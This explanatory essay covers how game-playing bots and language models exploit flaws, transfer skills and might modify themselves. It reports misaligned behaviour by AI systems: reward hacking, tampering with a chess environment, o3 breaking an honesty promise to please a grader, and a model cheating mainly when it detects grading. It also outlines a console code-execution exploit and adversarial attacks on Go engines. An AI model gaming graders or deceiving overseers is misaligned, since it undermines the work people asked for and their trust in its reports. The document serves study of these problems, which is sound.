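| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place. |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and jump in. |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. |
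| About 380 million | Seekers | Ride to the shelter on top of a box. |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter. |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, so they were surprised when the seekers began riding boxes, which the researchers called box surfing. The seekers bring a box to the edge of the play area, climb a locked ramp, step onto the box and glide to the shelter. This works because the command to move applies a force to the agent's own body whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it moves the box too.

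The welcome strategies did not differ sharply from the unwelcome ones. The designers had not scripted or rewarded the shelters either, but the shelters pleased them because they hoped to see tool use. They described surfing as one of several ways the agents exploited "small inaccuracies". In another, hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes. Training reinforced all of these strategies alike, because each won more games against the opponents of the time.

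One difference was that the surfers had opponents with a reason to stop them. The hiders responded by trying to lock every box, although small teams often ran out of time. In *CoastRunners*, nobody had a reason to force the boat out of its lagoon.

### What pressing buttons can do

People sometimes take comfort in the fact that a game-playing bot can only press buttons. Human players have shown how little that guarantees.

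Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4156*, presented a run of *Super Mario World*, a Super Nintendo game, that takes control of the console using controller inputs alone. Masterjun worked out the button presses in advance, and a device called TASBot fed them to a real console in front of an audience. The method goes roughly like this:

1. The player moves objects around so that the memory recording their positions holds particular values.
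2. A series of glitches creates an object that the finished game never uses.
3. The game looks for the instructions that control this object, goes to the wrong address, and ends up in the memory the player has arranged.
4. From there it jumps to the memory that records which buttons are down, and starts running those records as program instructions.

From then on, button presses serve as program code. Each controller supplies 16 bits, or two bytes. Eight controllers read three times per frame supply 48 bytes a frame, or about 2,900 bytes a second. The preparation takes around 100 seconds of a run that lasts less than two and a half minutes.

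A person can do it by hand. Kotaku reported that the player SethBling used a variation to jump straight to the closing credits, finishing the game in under a minute. Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* describes how he later wrote *Flappy Bird* into the console's memory in under an hour. He chose each byte by moving Mario to a particular coordinate, with every move worked out in his notes.

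The list of permitted actions is the same before and after the trick. Only the effects of those actions change.

Humans produced all the well-known cases of running new code on a console by playing a game. A bot that had learned to do this purely by playing would probably be famous, and none seems to be, though one may exist. The people who did it understood how the game's program works, and Masterjun thanks a helper for advice on its machine-level code. It would be hard for a bot that sees only the screen and the score, because arranging memory correctly earns no points until the last step, so the bot would have to find the whole sequence by chance. If the sequence needed 50 exact choices from 18 joystick actions, a random player would produce it with a probability of about $10^{-63}$. The *Q\*bert* bots also chose a new action only once every four frames, which is not often enough for many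 glitches.

In other settings, automated searches have found unintended ways to use their surroundings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions an electronic circuit, designed by artificial evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. The experiment's designers had considered the wiring but overlooked that a circuit can also act as an antenna.

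Language models are better placed to exploit a game than a joystick player because they can read and write code. By 2025, some had tampered with a chess environment instead of winning by their moves. If a model can run commands on the machine that stores the board, editing the board is one of its available actions, even if the designer had only chess moves in mind.

### Who deserves the credit

A sceptic could say that all of these exploits result from human mistakes and add nothing to what the bots can do. OpenAI picked a poor reward, *Q\*bert*'s programmers left a bug in, and the hide-and-seek simulation let agents push off from nothing.

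The sceptic is right to blame the people who write the rules, and Wiener's warning about a machine that wins a war game on points was also about them. But a flaw in the rules doesn't explain how an agent finds it. The flaw in the hide-and-seek simulation was there from the first episode, yet the seekers needed hundreds of millions of episodes to exploit it. They had to fetch a box, climb a ramp that their opponents had locked far away, get onto the box and steer it. Training also had to be large enough. Runs that used a quarter of the usual amount of experience for each adjustment (the batch size) never converged.

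The super weapons in *Elite Dangerous* came from a fault in the game, not from anything a bot discovered. A pointer led to the wrong data and gave a ship an impossible railgun, regardless of the pilot's skill. Comparing a trained bot with an untrained copy in the same game distinguishes such faults from learned exploits, such as surfing in hide-and-seek, which an untrained seeker doesn't do.

Some exploits take much more skill to discover than others. The boat in the lagoon had to time its turns. The *Q\*bert* bot's hopping failed more often than it worked, which suggests that it had very little control over the bug. Training can reinforce a lucky accident without any understanding. If a policy finds an exploit by chance in 1% of episodes, and each round of training doubles the odds, the exploit occurs in 56% of episodes after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

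The claim that the new skill isn't worth much also has some merit. If OpenAI had changed the simulation so that agents could push only against the ground, surfing would have become useless, while chasing would have worked as well as before. Still, nobody thinks Nintendo's programming errors explain away what SethBling did. It seems fairest to say that the designer made the exploit possible and the agents found it through training.

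### Playing to the grader

Training strengthened the circling of the boat in *CoastRunners* because circling earned points, and the boat needed no notion of a score. If someone had frozen its policy and then changed the scoring, it would have kept circling. A language model, whose answers are scored in training by an automated grader, might learn a more flexible strategy, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task.

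Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style $f$, the difference

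$$R(\text{grader wants } f, \text{ users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f, \text{ grader doesn't})$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. Simply stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and it picked out the right one.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

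In the most striking test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Beliefs about the grader thus shifted the rate by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one.

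The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the findings about o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

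The variety of the training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL*, which presents a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose that a round of training improves a trick specific to one task by 3 units, and improves the habit of asking what the grader will reward by 1 unit on each task, plus 0.05 units carried over from every other task. With ten tasks, the habit gains 1.45 units per task, which is less than the trick gains, but with 100 tasks it gains 5.95. The model assumes that the habit gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this should make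 such arguments easier to test.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) successfully predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions, using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began and one constant fitted to a single run. With such a prediction, a designer can change the reward before the exploit spreads.

The newest models exploit their tests less than the evidence above might suggest. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time. Low rates are encouraging, but they can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that aims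 for its grader's approval would tend to behave well when it recognises a test for cheating.

Another experiment suggests that a learned habit of cheating can remain limited to situations with signs of grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

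## How far learned skill carries outside training

A learned skill, like the habit of cheating in that experiment, can stay limited to situations that resemble training. Researchers use the word "transfer" for success in games or situations outside training. People often confuse transfer with two weaker achievements, or confuse those two with each other.

Suppose a developer trains a bot on 100 mazes, and its success rate on them rises from 40% to 95%. The bot has improved at the game it trained on, but it might only have memorised 100 routes. If it also solves 80% of new mazes from the same generator, it can handle variations of that game. If it then does well at a game about stacking boxes without further training, its skill carries over to a different game. AlphaZero's victories show only improvement at the games it trained on, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each one.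 DreamerV3 also handled variations, since it found diamonds in newly generated *Minecraft* worlds, but its team trained it from scratch for every other task.

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between more experience of the same tasks, new tasks under the same rules, and new sets of rules. They argue that developers have concentrated on the first two, and that the performance of language-model agents often collapses when the rules change.

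They also propose a way to tell whether two sets of rules, $E$ and $E'$, really differ for the player. They differ if

$$\sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big) > 0$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is everything the bot observes, does and receives as feedback in the first $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula requires that at least one way of playing reveal a difference. Repainting the bricks would satisfy this condition, since the bot would see different pictures, but most people would still call it the same game. The formula gives no threshold at which a variation becomes a different game, so that remains a matter of judgement.

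### Small changes to *Breakout*

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained bots on the ordinary game and then tested them, without further training, on versions with a different layout. One of their bots used A3C, a leading learning algorithm of the time, which trains a network on several copies of a game at once. The other used the team's own method, Schema Networks. These were the average scores, which can be negative because losing a ball costs points:

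| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paddle is a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| A wall stands in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| The bricks move to a random place after each hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, for example that a brick disappears and earns a point when the ball hits it. It chooses actions by working backwards from a possible reward to the steps that would produce it. These rules still held when the paddle was placed higher on the screen, so the bot had nothing to relearn. A3C had learned which actions to take for which screen images, and moving the paddle changed those images.

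In another test, hitting a brick earned or lost a point depending on its colour. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. The Schema Networks aimed for that side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C didn't favour either side. It averaged −3.80 points when given only the picture and 1.55 when also given labels.

Kansky and colleagues did not report how A3C scored on ordinary *Breakout*, and the scores they did report varied widely, with a spread of 20 points around that average of 0.60. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) includes the missing measurement in a similar experiment. A3C scored over 400 points on the original game and at most 3 on the variants. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on the changed game, also failed, and in some cases the earlier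 training made the results worse.

These are old results from small networks trained on only one layout. A bot trained that way can rely on accidental details, such as the exact height of the paddle, without penalty because those details never change during training. Later projects varied the training to address this.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go programs show that a bot can fail on unfamiliar positions even when the rules stay the same. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes bots trained only to beat the Go engine KataGo. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), these bots won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, yet amateurs beat them easily.

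The most successful method is the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a group that forms a closed ring, then slowly surrounds it. A good amateur would see the danger, but KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

More calculation doesn't solve the problem. The attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. Other programs share the weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. The weakness probably exists because strong players seldom let such rings of stones form, so a program that trains against itself gets little practice at judging them.

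KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this and two other defences worked:

- KataGo's network of December 2023 resisted the original attack, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, gives 27% at 65,536 visits. A different trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, won 91% of games at 512 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.
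- The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender against each other over many rounds. A new variant of the cyclic attack still beat the final defender in 90% of games.
- They replaced the usual kind of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a transformer. It played at just below superhuman strength and remained vulnerable to the original attack.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks as well. Another cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The defences tested have made the attacks harder to find and less reliable, but none has removed the weakness.

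A person who lost a game this way would probably watch for rings in the next one. KataGo's policy is frozen, so the same trick can keep working until the developers train a new network. KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but that showed only how well it played in the kinds of position those opponents produce.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

If a bot fails at a new game, its developers can train it on that game. But Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that a network can gradually lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn something new. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for a different thing, a measure of how much a bot's observations influence its actions. Loss of plasticity also differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

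In one experiment, networks learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and repeated this with thousands of different pairs, one after another. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early pairs, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a much simpler kind that can only add up weighted inputs.

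In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and did worse after each change. It also failed when the floor never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Even in a constant game, a learning bot's experience changes because its own behaviour changes.

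Most units in these networks had become nearly inactive, and the parameters had kept growing. Dohare and colleagues therefore proposed continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training that also keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. This method and a slight penalty on large parameters together let the ant keep learning.

By 2026, researchers had found the same problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) each time. At the end of every cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, and the smaller ones declined sooner.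 A curve fitted to the results predicts that the decline begins after

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

language blocks, where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. For a billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the size of a model postpones the decline by a factor of only $2^{0.8269}$, or about 1.8, so a larger model gains time but does not escape.

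The decline was much milder than the ant's collapse. Learning speed changed by small percentages, and differences between the languages often hid the effect. The formula comes from models smaller than the ones companies sell, so applying it to those is an extrapolation.

Abrupt changes between tasks may worsen the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that it shrinks when one task blends slowly into the next. But abrupt changes can't be the only cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw the decline even in models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Researchers don't fully agree on remedies. Dohare and colleagues reported that normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, made the loss of plasticity worse. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*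 (2026), a study of learning robots, cites evidence that one form of normalization helps, and tests that form alongside continual backpropagation.

A studio that trains a bot once and freezes it may never run into this problem, but it matters to anyone who hopes one bot will keep learning new games for years.

### Building a test that training hasn't touched

To find out whether a bot can play games it has not trained on, testers need a held-out test, which consists of games that neither the bot nor its developers have seen. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, is a good example of how much work this takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes roughly the following procedure:

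1. Designers invent games that require no language or cultural knowledge.
2. They check that each game differs from the others. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions together, the games are probably too similar.
3. Software plays each level at random. A level is acceptable only if random play solves it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although an opening level can be easier.
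4. Ten members of the public try the game. At least two of them must finish every level.
5. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration and holds back 110. It uses half of those to test companies' models and the other half for a competition.

The held-back games are harder than the public ones. The foundation also gave them different mechanics, because the private tests for its earlier puzzles had resembled the public examples. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them until little in the private test was new. The foundation suspects that this happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, which encode colours as numbers, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

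A leaked solution spoils a test more directly. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The models that Wu and colleagues studied did not do this, but all 183 levels they cleared were in public games, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than the same result on private games.

The software that people build around a model, known as a harness, can also supply much of the skill. It might describe the screen in words, keep notes or suggest a method for exploring. The foundation had researchers build harnesses with three public games in mind and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both times. The foundation takes this as evidence that hand-built harnesses don't carry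 over to unseen games. The example is less clear than that, because neither game was one of the original three and the harness still worked on one of them. Nobody could tell from the 97.1% alone how much of the skill belonged to the model.

### AdA and SIMA 2

The *Breakout* bots had trained on a single layout, but AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, trained on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combined a landscape, some objects, a goal and rules about what happens when certain objects touch, with around $10^{40}$ possible combinations. The training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at that point.

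AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after every attempt, but the network keeps its record of what happened, so AdA can use early attempts to experiment. In one test task, the goal is to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. Bringing one pair of objects together creates the cube, while bringing another pair together destroys an object that the player needs. The rules are hidden, so the player has to find out which pair does which and use that in the next attempt. On a set of hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts at roughly the pace of human players. Its parameters stayed frozen, so the improvement came from in-context learning.

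AdA had never seen these tasks, but it had practised in the same kind of world, with the same body and controls, and its whole training rewarded quick experimentation. It handled new rules if the relevant rules are those about touching objects, but only variations of one game if the game is the whole simulated world. In both cases it did something the *Breakout* bots could not, though nobody expected it to play an unrelated game such as chess.

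In Google DeepMind's tests on games that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the agent carried out far more instructions than the first SIMA had. The games included *ASKA*, a survival game about Vikings, and a research version of *Minecraft*. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on Gemini, the company's language model. It follows instructions in ordinary language and plays commercial 3D games from the picture on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind also said that it struggled with long tasks and precise control, and kept only a short memory of what had happened.

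These tests measured whether SIMA 2 could follow instructions in an unfamiliar game, which is easier than winning it. *Minecraft* was "unseen" only in the sense that SIMA 2 had not practised in it. Gemini had learned from a vast amount of text, which almost certainly included advice on how to play the game. DeepMind also showed that SIMA 2 could improve in a new game by practising on tasks that Gemini set and scored. Once a version has trained on a game this way, that game is no longer a held-out test for it.

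### Language models playing *Pokémon*

General language models can also play games directly, without special training for games. In 2025, *Pokémon*, a role-playing series from the 1990s, became a popular public test. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges a player must collect, while an older Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*.

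An independent developer had built Gemini a harness that read information from the game's memory, mapped the places the model had visited and let it call on separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Even with all this help, Gemini needed hundreds of hours to finish, much longer than most people who have played the game would need.

*Pokémon* is also a poor held-out test, because the internet is full of walkthroughs. A language model may already know from its training which badge comes next and which attacks work against which opponents. The game does test whether a model can stick to a plan for tens of thousands of actions, find its way around and recover from mistakes. These tasks are difficult, but success at them reveals little about how a model would deal with unknown rules.

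### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests exactly that. Its score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who see the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 would earn 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A score of 25% can therefore mean that a model solved every game at half the human efficiency, or that it solved a few games very well and failed the rest.

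At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the help that the models received:

| Model | Help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | A short general prompt and no tools | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in a run by OpenAI | Kept its reasoning and summarised older material | 38.3% |
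| Claude Opus 5 (July) | The official set-up | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Notes that the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Kept its reasoning and summarised older material | 99.9% |

The fourfold jump with Opus 5 may simply have come from practice on this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On *Witness*, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

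Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, and that the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across *Witness* as a whole, though by less. Both explanations may be partly right. Practice on puzzles like those in a test would raise a model's score most on that test, but could also make it somewhat better at puzzles in general.

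The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol started an argument about which kinds of help are fair. The model was the same in both cases, but the official set-up made it restart its reasoning at every move, like a player who can read his old notes but has forgotten why he wrote them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers. This rule seems sensible because a setting that would help with any long task can't contain the solution to a particular game.

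ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on held-back games. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7% even on the setting with the least new reasoning. On its highest setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to solve the games.

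Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, which control moved which object and what to do next. In a further experiment, where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

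These scores are good evidence that bots can play games they did not train on. Astra and Opus 5 may both have practised on similar puzzles, but the held-back games have mechanics that the public ones lack. The games are still a narrow sample. They wait for each move, so none requires quick reactions, and ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

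### Controlling a simulated robot

Robots require physical control, which language models rarely practise. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 test episodes.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later. The test episodes then changed the room's layout, the lighting and other details. The result is evidence that a general model can cope with variations of tasks it has briefly practised, on a machine it was not built to control.

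Success varied widely by task. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also mastered a toy piano and an abacus. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. The main difficulty was grasping. Every time a robot put a box on a shelf, it held the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

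How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the interface between them. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. Laurente-Ticong reports another experiment, in which Astra directed real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The improvement came from the interface, so neither success rate measures the model alone.

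### If the designers wanted a general player

A chess program that suddenly played *Breakout* well would astonish its designers. It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra exceeded its designed limits by solving a puzzle game it had never seen, because its designers were trying to build something that could handle unfamiliar problems.

One answer is that Astra did not exceed its design, because it did what its designers wanted. This treats their purpose as the limit. It fits AdA especially well, because DeepMind trained AdA to adapt and then measured whether it did. On this view, the surprising cases are the failures. A general player falls short of its design if it can't get laundry into a washing machine, a task that chess programs aren't designed to do.

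The other answer is that solving an unseen game always goes beyond the design. *ARC-AGI-3* treats general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for". On this view, the design is the list of problems the designers prepared for, which can't include a game they had never seen. The limit is what the designers expected. They may have expected Astra to solve many new games, but if they didn't know that a maze with guards existed, they could not have expected Astra to solve it by writing a separate program for the patrols.

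When designers train a bot to play unfamiliar games, its success at a new game fulfils their purpose, even if they couldn't predict how it would play. That success therefore doesn't show that the bot has escaped their intentions, but the unpredictability matters to anyone who has to test the bot before release. A studio can check how the bot plays every game on a list, but not how it will play a game that doesn't exist yet.

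Neither answer implies that Astra left its policy space, which no program can do. It also didn't need a wider interface, since it chose from the same few actions as the human players. Astra's designers might well have solved the same puzzles, because ordinary members of the public did. Astra was more efficient than the median player on nearly every level, but ARC Prize didn't test Astra's designers.

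## What self-modification would require

GPT-6 Astra wrote itself new tools for a maze with guards, but it did not change the network that wrote them. Self-modification goes further than ordinary learning, because the program changes its own structure, learning rule, code, goal or interface, and not only its parameters. For a chess bot, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What changes | Example |
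|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers in a fixed formula or network | The value of a bishop rises from 3 to 3.2. |
| Structure | The form of the formula or network | The formula gains a term for an exposed king. |
| Learning rule | The way experience changes the policy | The bot starts to learn more from losses than from wins. |
| Source code | Any of the program's instructions | The bot replaces its search with a faster one. |
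| Goal | What counts as success | The bot starts to count draws as wins. |
| Interface | The available observations and actions | The bot gains a command for offering a draw. |

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes only the parameters. AlphaZero's training, for example, did not change its layers or its learning rule. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues don't count Q-learning as self-modification, because they treat the whole learning procedure as a single policy.

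The levels overlap. A bot that can rewrite all of its code can also change its structure and learning rule, and its goal too if the reward function is part of that code. It may still be unable to change its interface, because the game's own code determines which commands the game accepts.

### Five requirements

To improve part of itself, whether a number, a rule or a whole program, a bot needs write access to that part so that it can replace the old version. It also needs a source of variations, such as random changes or suggestions from a language model. Most changes to a working program make it worse, so the bot needs a way to judge them. It needs persistent storage if the improvement is to outlast the current game, and enough computation to find an improvement in a reasonable time.

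The computation can be large. If a fraction $p$ of all variations are improvements and judging each one takes $n$ games of length $t$, finding an improvement takes on average

$$\frac{n \times t}{p}$$

Distinguishing a bot that wins 55% of its games from one that wins 50% takes about 400 games, because with fewer games the difference could easily be luck. If games last ten minutes and one variation in 100 is an improvement, a bot that tests variations of itself needs 400,000 minutes, or about nine months, to find an improvement. If the games run a thousand times faster, it needs less than seven hours.

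A learning rule like AlphaZero's avoids most of this trial and error, because it calculates which way to move each parameter. There is usually no such calculation for inserting a line of code, so programs that change their own code mostly have to try changes and see what happens.

### What the *Quake III* bots would have needed

The *Quake III* bots in the 4chan story could not have learned to stop fighting, because playing never altered their rules. Giving them the five requirements one at a time would show what they lacked.

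Even if the program could overwrite any of its rules, including the one that makes a bot fire at an enemy it can see, the rules would stay the same, because no part of the program would use this ability.

A routine that changed one rule at random every so often would eventually delete a bot's firing rule, and that bot would stop shooting. But the routine would be just as likely to delete the rule for picking up health, and it might later restore the firing rule, so the bots would become incompetent long before they became peaceful.

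The program therefore needs a score, so that it can keep good changes and undo bad ones. If the score were kills, the program would undo any change that stopped a bot from firing, because that bot would get no kills. Scoring each bot by its own deaths wouldn't work either, because an enemy that the bot spares can go on shooting at it. Scoring by total deaths on the server, with fewer being better, could lead to peace. If each of the 16 bots kills twice a minute, there are 32 deaths a minute. If one bot stops firing, there are 30, and the program keeps the change. However, choosing this score is practically asking for peace, so peaceful bots would be doing what their designer wanted.

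The program must also save the new rules to disk, or the original ones will return whenever the server restarts.

The remaining requirement is computing time. The number of deaths varies by chance, so telling 30 a minute from 32 takes about an hour of play under each set of rules, or two hours per comparison. Suppose that one random change in 1,000 makes a bot harmless. Working on one bot at a time, the program would need about 16,000 comparisons, or 32,000 hours, to make all 16 harmless. That is a little under four years, so the timing in the story would have been just about possible.

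Even then, the bots might be broken rather than peaceful. A bot that keeps running into a wall also reduces the number of deaths, and random changes would probably produce broken bots far more often than bots that had lost only their firing rule. A visitor might well find 16 broken bots standing still, but they would be unlikely to run for the nearest weapons when he fired a shot.

### The Gödel machine

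The *Quake III* example relies on a statistical test that can make mistakes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter test, which is that a program should rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. He named this theoretical design after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works roughly like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs.
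2. Its designers supply axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the machine's own starting code.
3. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs about possible rewrites.
4. If it proves that making a certain rewrite now has a higher expected value than keeping the present code, the machine makes the rewrite. This can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

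The condition for a rewrite is

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

where $u$ is the expected future reward. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the machine has to consider rewrites that it might find later. Suppose one rewrite would bring the total future reward to 110, but by waiting a little the machine would find another that brings it to 120. The condition is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with sound axioms can't prove it and will keep searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms.

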